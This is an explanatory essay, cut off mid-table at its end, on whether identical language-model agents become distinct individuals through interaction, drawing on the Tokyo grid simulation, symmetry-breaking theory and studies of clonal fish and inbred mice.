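# Whether identical language-model agents develop distinct individualities by interacting

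## Identical agents, and what would count as individuality

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of writing to continue a text one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is a second program that repeatedly calls the model to choose actions or write messages, and usually keeps notes of what has happened so far. A developer can run thousands of agents on one model. If these agents also share their instructions and start with empty notes, they are about as close to identical as software agents get. The question is whether they become different individuals by interacting with one another.

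Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) ran an experiment at the University of Tokyo in which ten identical language-model agents were scattered over an empty square field. None had a character, a job or a past. At each step, an agent could write to those nearby, revise its notes, and move one square or stay put. After a hundred steps, the agents might still be alike, or one might have become a leader and another a loner. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* concludes that individuality can emerge through interaction. If this is right, testing one copy of a model may not show how the others will behave, because it relies on the homogeneity assumption that copies behave alike.

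### How an LLM agent works

The trained model that drives an agent is its base model. It consists of a fixed series of calculations and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each token passes through a stack of layers that combine it with information from earlier tokens, after which the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then draws one token from those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Unlikely tokens turn up fairly often at a high temperature, while at 0 the program always takes the most probable token.

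A prompt is the text given to the model. In the Tokyo simulation, each prompt contained the agent's name and coordinates, its latest summary, and an instruction to write a message, summarise the situation, or choose a move. Prompts for messages and summaries also included whatever nearby agents had just written. An agent's only memory was its summary, which the model wrote afresh at every step and the program pasted into the prompts that followed.

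Memory here means text that an agent writes about its past and receives again later. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, distinguishes this kind of external store from two other things that researchers call memory in LLMs: the knowledge stored in the weights during training, and the context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. Copies share the same weights, and the contents of the context window are lost when a call ends unless the program supplies them again, so only the external store both persists between calls and differs between copies.

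The weights themselves normally stay as they are during a run, because changing them takes a lot of data and computing power. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that improves by rewriting its own store of skills, draws the consequence that all adaptation must then come from the input. It writes the behaviour of such an agent as a formula, slightly simplified here:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

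The left side is the probability that the agent does *a* in situation *s* with memory *M*. On the right, *p* is the model's probability of doing *a* after reading one particular note *c*, and μ is the probability that the agent's retrieval rule selects that note from memory. The sum runs over all the notes the rule might select. Copies share *p*, and they also share μ if they run the same program. Two such copies in the same situation with the same memory therefore have the same probability of doing any given thing. They may still act differently, because each makes its own random draw, but their tendencies can differ only if *s* or *M* differs.

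Two copies can therefore differ only through the prompt, the accumulated text and chance. Chance can also have lasting effects. If an odd word happens to go into one agent's notes, and those notes go into its next prompt, the two copies will from then on have different probabilities for what they write next.

Beckmann and Butlin point out that within a conversation the model carries along much more than the words, because it stores internal vectors for each token and later tokens draw on them. But these vectors aren't a separate source of difference between identical agents, since the model computes them from the text and the weights. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes them from the transcript, and they come out almost exactly the same.

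The rule about weights has exceptions. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's memory of a user into the model itself, and two agents trained separately in this way would no longer be copies in the strict sense. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, memory in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, so most deployed agents keep theirs in an outside store that people can read. Deleting that store returns the agent to its starting point.

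Text can carry a good deal of an agent's individuality, even if a few paragraphs of notes may seem a flimsy basis for it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), the experimenters swapped two agents' memory and conversation state, and the transplanted state governed how the agents then behaved.

### What "identical" leaves different

Agents start out identical if they have the same base model, the same instructions, no assigned character and an empty memory. They can still differ in other ways. Each needs a name or number so that the others can address it. If the agents occupy a space, each also has its own position, which determines whose messages it receives. The Tokyo agents, for example, started on random squares and received messages only from agents within five squares. Where agents take turns, order matters too, because only the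 first speaker has nothing to reply to. Takata and colleagues avoided this difference by having all ten Tokyo agents act at once.

These small remaining differences may be enough to affect a measurement. Takata and colleagues gave their ten agents a personality questionnaire before the agents had exchanged any messages, and nine came out as one type and the tenth as another. The researchers suggest that the tenth agent's name and starting position could explain the difference, because the prompts were otherwise identical. It might also have been chance.

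Random draws are the last remaining difference, and outputs can vary even at temperature 0, which should remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the outputs diverged further after that.

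The cause was rounding. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add figures. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the choice between two tokens that are almost equally probable. After the company rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were the same. With that fix, two copies at temperature 0 that received the same prompts would keep producing the same text indefinitely. Only a difference in name, place, turn or surroundings could make their outputs diverge.

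### Three tests

Students of animal behaviour have had to decide what they mean by personality, and their definition transfers fairly well. In *Repeatability and consistency of individual behaviour*, a study of harvest mice, it is a set of differences between individuals that stay consistent over time and across situations. For LLM agents, a disposition is likewise a tendency to act in a certain way that lasts across time and situations, and individuality means lasting differences in disposition that arose during the run. A claim that interaction produces individuality then has to pass three tests:

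1. Difference: the agents act, write or answer differently from one another.
2. Persistence: the same agents go on differing in the same way, later and in other situations.
3. Social cause: the difference comes from what passed between the agents, and would not have arisen without it.

The thousand texts about Feynman pass the test of difference and fail the other two. Eight runs wrote "New York City", but that doesn't show a lasting preference for vaguer addresses. No run kept any memory of its answer, so if the question were asked again, different runs might give that answer. The runs also never interacted with one another.

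Persistence requires consistency both over time and across contexts, and an agent can show one without the other. Chotard, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees*, remark that primate researchers rarely measure both in the same animals outside experiments. They tried to do so by observing 22 chimpanzees in two separate periods, as the animals fed, rested, socialized and spent time alone. The equivalent for an LLM agent would be to test it again later and also to give it a new task or new partners. An agent that writes cautious messages for fifty steps of one conversation may be doing so only because of the topic.

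Questionnaire results need careful interpretation. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) cites evidence that trivial changes in the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers can dramatically alter an LLM's result on a personality test. A difference between two agents that disappears when the answers change order is unlikely to reflect a disposition.

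Apart from its name and surroundings, an agent's notes are the only place where a lasting difference can be stored. In that sense, a sceptic would be right that even a persistent difference is only an agent following its notes. But we can still find out whether the notes affect behaviour beyond the facts they record. Suppose an agent's notes record that a partner broke a promise. If the agent then distrusts that partner, it is using a stored fact. If it also becomes slower to trust strangers in an unrelated task, there is some reason to call the change a disposition.

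The test of social cause is the easiest to skip, because when agents talk and afterwards differ, it seems obvious that talking caused the difference. An experiment with fish shows how that inference can go wrong. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, studied the Amazon molly, an all-female species whose young are genetic copies of the mother. They split each brood three ways. Some fish lived alone from birth, while others lived in groups of four for their first 7 or 28 days and then alone. At seven weeks, each fish swam in an open tank on four occasions while a camera tracked how far it went.

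Among the fish that had lived apart from birth, differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in behaviour, although the researchers had predicted that isolated clones would turn out much alike. That share is called repeatability, and the harvest-mouse paper cites an average of 0.37 across animal studies, so the fish showed an ordinary amount of individuality. Contact with other fish did not increase it, and if anything the most social fish varied slightly less. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) later reported in *Author Correction* that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but both findings held in the corrected analysis.

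The fish were not completely isolated, because only a sponge divided the tanks and they could still smell one another. The researchers acknowledge that tiny differences in such cues may have set the fish on different paths. Still, had they studied only fish that grew up together, they might well have concluded that social interaction caused differences that arise without it. The same mistake is possible with LLM agents. Although an LLM is not a growing animal, an agent that reads its own notes at every step can build on small accidents with no other agent present.

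An isolation control, a comparison run in which the same agents cannot exchange messages, guards against this mistake. If the agents drift apart just as far without messages, conversation was not the cause. The talking agents can also end up more alike than the isolated ones. Bierbach and colleagues note that social life can in principle make individuals more different, through hierarchies and specialisation, or more alike, through copying and the benefits of conformity.

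### Roles, personas and minds

A role is the part an agent plays in a group or task, and it may end when the situation changes. Developers often assign roles, but roles can also appear unprompted. The Tokyo group's later study, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), put agents near a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too crowded, and reported an altruistic role that nobody had programmed. To count as individuality, the altruism would have to persist when the agent moved to a different setting.

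A persona is a character description written into an agent's instructions before the run. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, agents running on the same model each receive a personality such as "Skeptical" or "Aggressive", a field of expertise, and core beliefs such as "Precision outweighs speed". Such agents may well differ, and keep differing, but their differences came from the prompt, so they are evidence of how well a model keeps to a description.

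In earlier simulated societies, researchers generally wrote each character in advance. For *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph describing the identity of each of 25 villagers, including a pharmacy shopkeeper "who loves to help people", and entered each paragraph as that agent's first memories.

A separate question is how many minds, if any, ten agents amount to. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin defend three answers. A mind might be the model as it runs through one conversation, the part of that conversation in which one stable character is active, or the machinery in the model that produces this character wherever it appears. (They call such a character a persona whether or not anyone wrote it down, a wider use of the word than the one above.) On the last view, ten agents that all kept to the model's usual helpful-assistant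 character could be a single mind, even if one of them were reliably more cautious than the other nine.

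## Theories of how identical agents come to differ

### Perfectly identical agents stay identical

Strictly speaking, interaction cannot make perfectly identical agents different. Computer scientists have known this since 1980, when Dana Angluin studied networks of processors that have no names and all run the same program. Such a network may need a leader, so exactly one processor must be marked as leader and all the others as non-leaders. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, credits Angluin with proving that processors in a ring cannot elect one unless they start with distinct identities.

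The lecture notes *Leader Election* give the argument as a short induction. If every processor on the ring starts a round in the same state, they all send the same messages and therefore all receive the same messages. They then do the same calculation and finish the round in the same state, so the same reasoning applies to the next round. If one processor ever declares itself leader, every other processor does so in the same round.

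Two identical LLM agents would stay identical if they had no names, wrote at the same moment, and ran at temperature 0 on a server that always rounded the same way. If one wrote, "I'll lead and you follow," the other would write the same sentence. Each might then agree to follow, which would leave two followers. Their notes would still match word for word after a million messages.

The proof applies only when the program is deterministic and the network looks the same from every position. A ring meets the second condition, but a star doesn't, because one processor sits in the middle. *Symmetry breaking in anonymous networks* therefore describes Angluin's impossibility result as covering only certain networks. In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, Blanchard and Guerraoui write that researchers have known since Angluin's paper that identical processors need some "grain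 of salt" to tell themselves apart, such as an uneven network or independent random bits. They argue that these requirements are stronger than necessary when timing is taken into account.

The Tokyo agents' names, random positions and randomly sampled words introduced small differences between them. So the claim that interaction produces individuality has to mean that conversation enlarges or preserves small differences that came from elsewhere, and that these would have faded or stayed small without it.

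### What chance can do

Random sampling is one place the first difference can come from, and there is an exact limit on how well it separates copies of one model. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider *N* agents that each choose one of *K* targets at the same moment, without seeing what the others choose. If the agents run on one model and read the same prompt, they all draw from one probability distribution *p*, which gives target *k* the probability p_k. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns the probability that all the agents choose different targets:

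P(all different) = N! · e_N(p) ≤ (1 − 1/K) · (1 − 2/K) · … · (1 − (N−1)/K)

The term e_N(p) is the sum, over every set of *N* different targets, of the product of the targets' probabilities. The factor N! is the number of ways to assign the targets in a set to the *N* agents. The right-hand side is the best case, in which every target is equally likely. The first agent can then choose any target, the second must avoid one of the *K* targets, the third must avoid two, and so on. The calculation is the same as in the puzzle about how often two people in a room share a birthday.

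Two identical agents choosing independently among eight targets will pick different ones at most 87.5% of the time (1 − 1/8). Any preference for some targets over others lowers this rate. If the model chooses one target half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining seven, the agents choose differently only about 71% of the time. Ten agents choosing among ten targets will all pick different ones at most about once in 2,800 attempts (10!/10¹⁰). No change to the shared prompt or the temperature can raise these limits. Agents can agree every time, however, if their model puts all its probability on one target.

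The limit applies to a single choice. To clear eight targets in four steps, two agents have to pick different targets at every step, with eight, six, four and then two targets left. If they draw from a shared distribution each time, their chance of success is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.27. But if each agent remembers its own first choice, their prompts differ after that step, and they may stop sharing a distribution.

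Without such a memory, chance produces different actions but leaves the tendencies alone, as it did in the thousand texts about Feynman.

### What labels can do

The other obvious source of a first difference is a label, such as a name or a number. If two agents' prompts contain different labels, their inputs are no longer identical, so Angluin's proof doesn't apply. The labels still may not affect the model's output.

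Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench to find out. Two agents running on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, have ten steps to take eight targets, which in one scenario are coloured balls on a table. They cannot exchange messages. In a competitive episode, an agent gets the ball it chooses unless its partner chooses the same one, in which case neither gets anything. In a cooperative episode, both must choose the same ball in the same step. An episode counts as a success only if the agents take all eight targets.

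At temperature 0, agents with identical prompts never completed a competitive episode on the table, and neither did agents labelled Leader and Follower. The label "Leader" does not determine which balls belong to the leader, so both agents' reasoning led them to the same conspicuous ball. They collided, changed their minds in the same way, and collided again. A higher temperature made them act differently on some steps, but it also made them fail to coordinate in cooperative episodes. Yuan and colleagues call this double failure the symmetry trap.

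Having agents predict what their partners will do, an approach known as theory of mind, raised their success in competitive episodes. But prediction is a limited way for identical agents to differ, because an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time in cooperative episodes, where the agents would have agreed anyway, but only about 30% of the time in competitive ones.

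The method that worked was a block of instructions, also called Theory of Scene, that asks each agent to work out from the shared situation whether the targets call for one agent or both, divide the whole job accordingly, and take the part that goes with its label. With this rule, a single bit of difference between the agents was enough for them to coordinate. At temperature 0, agents called A0 and A1 completed 92.7% of competitive episodes, and agents called Leader and Follower completed all of them. Agents with the same instructions but identical descriptions completed 0.7%, or one episode in 150.

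Raising the temperature to 0.7 or 1.0 lifted the success rate of the identically described agents to only 12.7% and 11.3%. Two agents that chose evenly among the remaining targets would do much better. They could afford six collisions in ten steps, and a short calculation shows they would finish in time about 98% of the time. The identical agents therefore fail both because they share a distribution and because that distribution is very lopsided. Careful reasoning about the same scene leads both copies to the same target, and sampling at ordinary temperatures barely varies their choices.

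Agents can also differ in what they see. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order in which one agent read the list of targets, the success rate of agents with the simplest kind of prompt rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in competitive episodes and fell from 96.7% to zero in cooperative ones. Each agent still favoured whatever stood out on its own list, but the lists were now in different orders. In any simulation where agents occupy different places, two agents with the same habits can therefore seem to have opposite habits because they are looking at different things.

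A second proposition quantifies the trade-off. Let δ be the total variation distance between two agents' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no target in common. With K targets, the probability that the agents choose different targets is at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/K, and the probability that they choose the same one is at most 1 − δ. For eight targets and δ = 0.5, these limits are about 0.97 and 0.5. Two agents with permanently different preferences will tend to choose different targets, but they will also have trouble choosing the same one when a job needs both of them.

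The successful DivvyBench agents avoided this drawback by differing only where the target required it. Their division of labour illustrates a role but is poor evidence of individuality, because each agent should take over the other's share if their labels are swapped.

### How memory can preserve an accident

For a chance difference to last, one choice has to affect the next. The simplest model of this is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. Each agent has an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. To choose between two actions, the agent draws a ball at random, takes the action assigned to that colour, puts the ball back, and adds another ball of the same colour. The urn is the agent's memory, and all the agents follow the same rule.

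The first choice is equally likely to be red or blue. After one red choice, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After another red choice, it rises to 3/4. The probability that an agent's first two choices are both red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after *n* choices, every possible number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). After a hundred choices, an agent is just as likely to have chosen red 7 times as 50 times. If each choice were an independent fair coin toss instead, about 95% of agents would have chosen red between 40 and 60 times.

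These differences stabilise over time. After a hundred choices the urn contains 102 balls, so one more ball changes the share of red by less than a percentage point. The share also has no tendency to return to the middle, because its expected value after the next draw equals its present value. Each agent's share approaches a fixed value, which can be anything between 0 and 1, so ten agents with the same rule and starting state end up with ten different, stable propensities.

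The urn model also produces repeatability, the share of variation that lies between individuals. Once the urns have settled, the variance between the agents' propensities is 1/12 and the variance of a single red-or-blue choice across the population is 1/4, so repeatability is 1/3. This is close to the average of 0.37 for animals, but only by coincidence, since the figure depends on how many balls the urn held at the start. With *m* balls of each colour, repeatability is 1/(2m + 1), so starting with ten of each would lower it to about 0.05.

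This roughly applies to LLM agents, with the starting balls corresponding to the tendencies a model has from training and the added balls to notes. If the trained tendencies are strong and each note has little influence, agents will differ only slightly, however long they run, but if a few early notes dominate the prompt, small accidents can lead to large differences between agents.

The comparison is loose because a Tokyo agent rewrote its summary at every step, so old notes could disappear. Forgetting can still leave the agents different. If one removes a random ball after each draw, so that the urn never grows, every urn eventually becomes entirely red or entirely blue. But a language model brings its trained tendencies to every call, which is like adding fresh balls of both colours, and this would tend to make the agents more alike.

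The agents in this example never interact, so lasting differences alone do not prove a social cause. Interaction could even remove the differences. If each agent added a ball for every choice that any agent made, including its own, all the urns would have the same contents and the agents would share one propensity. Habits would then come to differ between separate groups but not within them.

### Cells that differentiate together

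Some theories make interaction essential. In the 1990s, Kunihiko Kaneko and Tetsuya Yomo proposed one, called isologous diversification, to explain how cells with the same genes become different kinds of cell. In their model, each cell contains a network of chemicals that help produce one another and whose quantities rise and fall in a cycle. The cells affect one another by taking nutrients from a shared medium and releasing chemicals into it. A cell that has grown enough divides into two with nearly the same contents.

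The cells all follow the same equations, and at first they cycle in step. As they multiply and draw on the same medium, this shared rhythm becomes unstable, and the tiny differences left by each division grow. Some cells are then at the peak of their cycle while others are at its low point. Later these groups also differ in their average chemical composition. Dividing cells pass that composition on to their daughters, which produces several distinct types of cell.

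Angluin's argument still holds here. If every division were exactly equal, the cells would remain identical. The shared medium determines whether an initial difference fades or grows, but it does not create that difference. Conversation could plausibly play the same role among LLM agents.

The urn and the cell model lead to different predictions about isolated agents. Agents that work like urns should become different whether or not they can talk. In Kaneko and Yomo's model, the cells depend on one another, so a cell alone in the medium shouldn't differentiate. The types also stabilize one another, so if a disturbance removes many cells of one type, some of the remaining cells change type to replace them.

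Takashi Ikegami, one of the researchers behind the Tokyo experiment, has a similar theory called Community First. As Takata and colleagues describe it, agents first gather, and individuality then develops within the group. They say the theory draws on studies of real animal communities. It reverses the usual design of simulated societies, in which the characters come first. If the theory is right, an agent that never joins a group should not develop much of a character, so finding one that did would count against it.

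In the slides for his talk *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, Ikegami locates agency at the boundary between the individual and society. He defines collective agency as a relocation of predictive information from individuals to the group, so that an observer would learn less about a member's next move from its own history and more from its relations with the others. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with individuality in the sense of lasting dispositions. If an agent's behaviour mostly reflects its relations, that behaviour may be a role it has in its current group, and there is no strong reason to expect it to continue after the agent joins a different one.

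### Identical mice in one large cage

Studies of genetically identical animals come closest to testing these theories experimentally. The best known is *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* by Freund and colleagues (2013), which Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reproduces with notes. For three months, the researchers kept 40 inbred female mice, all four weeks old at the start, in one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

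The main measure was roaming entropy, which describes how evenly a mouse spreads its time over the enclosure. A mouse that keeps to a few favourite spots scores low even if it runs about a lot. Freund and colleagues divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's scores. The variance in this total among the mice grew 22-fold between the first period and the last, from 0.001 to 0.022. At the end, mice with higher totals also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, with a correlation of 0.46.

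The factor of 22 is weaker evidence of divergence than it looks, because gaps between running totals widen even when no mouse changes. If each mouse had repeated its first score in all four periods, the gaps between the totals would have grown fourfold and the variance sixteenfold. Better evidence is that a mouse's early score did not significantly predict how fast its total rose later, so the mice were not simply continuing as they had begun.

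A later study of 38 mice, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, avoids the problem by using average nightly scores instead of totals. The variation between individuals still increased over 12 weeks, as some mice kept roaming widely while others gradually settled down. This makes it much more likely that the mice in the original experiment did diverge.

Neither result shows that living together caused the differences. All the mice in the large enclosure lived together, so nobody knows what they would have done alone. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard housing. Enrichment increased variability in some traits but not in others. However, this comparison tests the effect of enriched housing, not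 the effect of having neighbours.

### Clonal fish reared apart

The Amazon molly experiment in the previous section was designed to fill this gap by keeping some fish alone from birth. In the original analysis, Bierbach and colleagues estimated a repeatability of 0.35 for the 31 fish that had always lived alone, 0.35 for the 31 that had spent a week in a group, and 0.29 for the 32 that had spent four weeks in one. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.52 for the isolated fish and intervals about as wide for the other two groups. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that individuality can develop without direct contact, and weaker evidence that contact does not affect how much individuality develops.

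Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, separated 26 clonal mollies at birth to find out when differences in their behavior begin. They photographed each fish every three seconds during daylight for ten weeks. The fish already differed on their first day, when the repeatability of their swimming speed was 0.65. The differences then widened gradually, and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth.

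This looks much like the urn. The researchers take the gradual divergence among the fish as a sign of positive feedback, in which behaviour changes a fish or its surroundings in ways that reinforce the behaviour. Behaviour in later weeks also predicted future behaviour better than behaviour in early weeks did, just as an urn with many balls is more predictable than one with few. The main difference is that urns start with the same contents, while these fish already differed before they had had much chance to learn.

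Some of that initial difference may come from the mothers. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks, each in its own tank. About half of the fish lived in water that smelled of a predator. The smell made them slower and keener to stay near shelter but did not change how much they differed from one another. In both groups, individual differences became more repeatable with age.

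The influence of mother and individual varied surprisingly between behaviours. The identity of a fish's mother accounted for about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and the individual fish for only about 6%. For time spent near shelter, the individual accounted for about 27% and the mother for 2%. The mothers were clones too, so the differences they passed on were not genetic, and their own behaviour did not predict that of their young.

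This weakens the earlier results on swimming speed, because part of what looked like individuality may have been a difference between families. Laskowski and colleagues found no effect of the mother, but with 26 fish from eight mothers they may have been unable to detect one. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that their larger sample explains the discrepancy. Individual differences in the use of shelter are harder to dismiss, and their repeatability had passed 0.5 by the fourth week.

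So the fish can become different without living together, assuming that traces of other fish in the water have no effect. This counts against the strong version of Community First, in which the group has to come before the individual, as a general rule about living things. It doesn't settle the matter for LLM agents, because fish are born with small accidental physical differences that have no equivalent in copies of a model. If isolated copies also became different, an experimenter could record and replay everything that might have caused it.

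### Mice that changed company

Individuality can develop in isolation, but company may still affect it. Torquet, Marti and colleagues (2018), in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, kept groups of male inbred mice in an enclosure called Souris City. To drink, a mouse had to go through a gate alone and choose the left or right arm of a small maze. One arm offered sugar water and the other plain water, and the researchers swapped the bottles every few days. Some mice followed the sugar, while a little over a fifth kept returning to the same side regardless of where it was.

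The researchers then regrouped 29 mice from parallel enclosures, putting those that switched sides least in one enclosure and those that switched most in another. Each new group included both residents and newcomers. Three weeks later, both groups again contained the full range from stubborn to flexible mice, much as Kaneko and Yomo's cells restore a missing type.

Measurement noise could explain part of this. In a group selected for low scores, some mice will have scored low only by luck, so the group will look more varied when measured again. But luck should affect residents and newcomers equally, and among the mice that had switched least, the two sets had similar scores before the move and clearly different ones afterwards. The activity of their dopamine neurons, which help regulate motivation and choice, also differed.

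The newcomers had changed their home as well as their companions, so the move itself may have contributed, although the enclosures were built alike. This is still better evidence of a social cause than observations of animals that merely grew up together, however many there are, because the researchers changed the mice's companions and the behaviour then changed. The change also appeared in a task that each mouse did alone, which suggests that it reflected more than a mouse's position in the group. The habits were not very lasting, since behaviour that had been stable for weeks changed within three weeks of a change of neighbours.

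## Open-ended simulations that start from identical agents

Torquet and colleagues learned something about the cause of their mice's habits by changing the animals' companions. Takata and colleagues, in Tokyo, could do something similar with language-model agents by changing how far messages travelled, including setting the distance to zero. They described one run in detail, with messages reaching five squares, and most of their examples of individuality come from it. They also ran the simulation ten times at each of six distances, and those sixty runs provide the best evidence about what caused the individuality.

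### One step on the grid

The ten agents ran on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model that Meta released in July 2023, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The field was 50 squares by 50 and wrapped round, so an agent that walked off the top edge reappeared at the bottom. In its first summary, agent 0 placed itself at (24, 48) and recorded a greeting from agent 1 at (26, 2). Because the field wrapped round, the two were only four squares apart.

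At each step, each of the ten agents first wrote a message based on its own summary and the messages it had last received. The program delivered each message to every agent within five squares of the sender, counting a diagonal move as one, and sent "No Messages" to any agent with no other agent in range. Each agent then rewrote its summary using the new messages and chose a move based on that summary. A run of 100 steps took 3,000 calls to the model and about six hours on one high-end chip.

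The model could write at most 256 tokens at a time, so an agent's whole memory had to fit into roughly 200 words.

The block of squares within an agent's five-square range covers just under 5% of the field, so an agent placed at random has about a 64% chance of starting with no neighbour in range. Some agents soon met others, while the rest spent most of the run alone. This allows a rough comparison between agents with more and less contact, although the researchers did not choose which agents fell into each group.

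### Who stayed put

All the agents mostly moved up or right and rarely went down or left. They stayed put less than half as often as they made either of the two common moves. According to *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, GPT-4 also favoured some commands over others, and the favoured commands changed when the researchers renamed the directions. This bias comes from the model all the agents share, so it cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore looked for individual differences in how often each agent stayed put.

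Agents 0, 1, 2 and 9 stayed often, while agents 3 and 7 did not. Agents 5 and 8 began to stay only after they had come within messaging range of other agents. The researchers counted agents within this range of each other as a cluster, and concluded that the agents that stay are those that have been in a cluster.

Agents 5 and 8 acted differently before and after they met other agents, which is fairly good evidence that meeting others changed their behaviour. But standing still next to someone you are talking to is a sensible response to the situation. It would be a disposition only if the agent kept doing it after the others had gone.

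A single encounter may have had a lasting effect on agent 9, which was in a cluster at the first step and never again, yet kept staying in place often. However, agent 9 was the only agent whose personality type differed from the rest before any agent had sent a message, so its name or starting square may have made it inclined to stay from the beginning. With only one such agent, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

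Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an agent that stands still gives others time to come within range. Clustering and staying would then go together even if conversation had no influence on movement. The single run can't rule this out, although comparing message ranges helps.

### Caves, treasure and hashtags

The field was empty, but the agents soon began writing about things in it. At step 4, one message mentioned a nearby cave system that could provide resources and shelter. The researchers attribute this message to agent 2, but the writer introduces itself as agent 4, so either the label is wrong or the agent confused itself with a neighbour. Agent 0 mentioned a hidden treasure at step 10, and at step 16 it claimed that the surrounding trees formed a pattern like a map. A hill appeared in the messages at step 19.

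Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Takata and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, pick out every word for a feature or object in the environment, then plotted where and when four of these words appeared. "Cave" and "hill" occurred around one cluster, and "treasure" and "trees" around another.

Agent 0's summaries show how these inventions persisted. At step 1, it wrote that it had no specific goal and had just met another agent. By step 100, its summary described an alliance of ten agents looking for treasure, with rotating leadership and regular check-ins, in which agent 0 would lead the investigation into the trees. An accidental phrase had passed from a message into the notes and then into later prompts, and had given agent 0 a role, at least in its summary. Nobody tested whether agent 0 would be keener than the others to lead anything else.

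Shared words do not prove that agents learned them from one another. Agent 9 often wrote "cave system", but the first cave appeared at step 4, and the cluster analysis indicates that agent 9 had been out of range of everyone since step 1. If so, agent 9 invented the cave independently, as one might expect from a copy of the same model in the same empty field. However, at step 19, agent 2 agreed with a suggestion that it attributed to agent 9, which could be an old memory, another invention, or a sign of contact that the analysis missed.

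The hashtags are better evidence of transmission. Agent 0 used "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition" in its first message. Agent 1, in the same cluster, adopted all three, and so did agent 8 after joining them. The agents kept using the tags until step 34. Any copy of the model might come up with "#cooperation" unprompted, but agents 1 and 8 are very unlikely to have invented "#agent0" themselves.

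Copying of this kind makes the members of a cluster more alike and the clusters more different from one another, as happens when Pólya's urns share their added balls. A distinctive vocabulary in one cluster is therefore weak evidence about the individuality of its members.

Takata and colleagues found that summaries varied more between agents than messages did. They converted every message and summary into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. They then reduced the vectors to a two-dimensional map. The messages clustered around a few topics, while the summaries spread widely by agent. The researchers explain that messages are open to influence from all nearby agents, whereas a summary is private.

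This seems plausible, because private notes, unlike replies, don't have to stay on the subject. But readers have to judge the difference from two plots, and a summary naturally includes details such as the writer's position and whom it has met. Ten people with much the same temperament would also write different diary entries if they had spent the day in different places.

### Emotions and personality types

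The researchers next ran the messages through a program that scores text for sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. Joy scores were high throughout. Several times, joy fell just as fear rose in both agents 0 and 1, which belonged to the same cluster. Agents 2, 4 and 6 also formed a cluster, but their scores did not move together. Agent 6's messages showed anger for a period around step 50, agent 4's showed a rise in love around step 90, and agent 5's showed a few moments of sadness.

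These episodes are brief and appear in the wording of messages, so they are weak evidence of temperament. A treasure-hunting agent that warns others about possible dangers may score higher on fear simply because its messages mention danger.

The questionnaire result comes closest to the ordinary idea of personality. The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator uses 93 questions to assign a four-letter type: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Takata and colleagues asked each agent the questions before the run and after step 100, in place of the usual instruction to choose a move.

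Before the run, agents 0 to 7 answered every question identically. Agents 8 and 9 differed slightly from them on thinking versus feeling, which changed that letter of agent 9's personality type. By the end, the agents had five different types. The table lists these results alongside what the researchers reported about who each agent was with and how it moved.

| Agent | Reported company | Stayed put | Type before | Type after |
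|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | With agent 1, later also 8 | Often | INFJ | ESFJ |
| 1 | With agent 0, later also 8 | Often | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 2 | With agents 4 and 6 | Often | INFJ | ISTJ |
| 3 | Apparently none | Rarely | INFJ | ENTJ |
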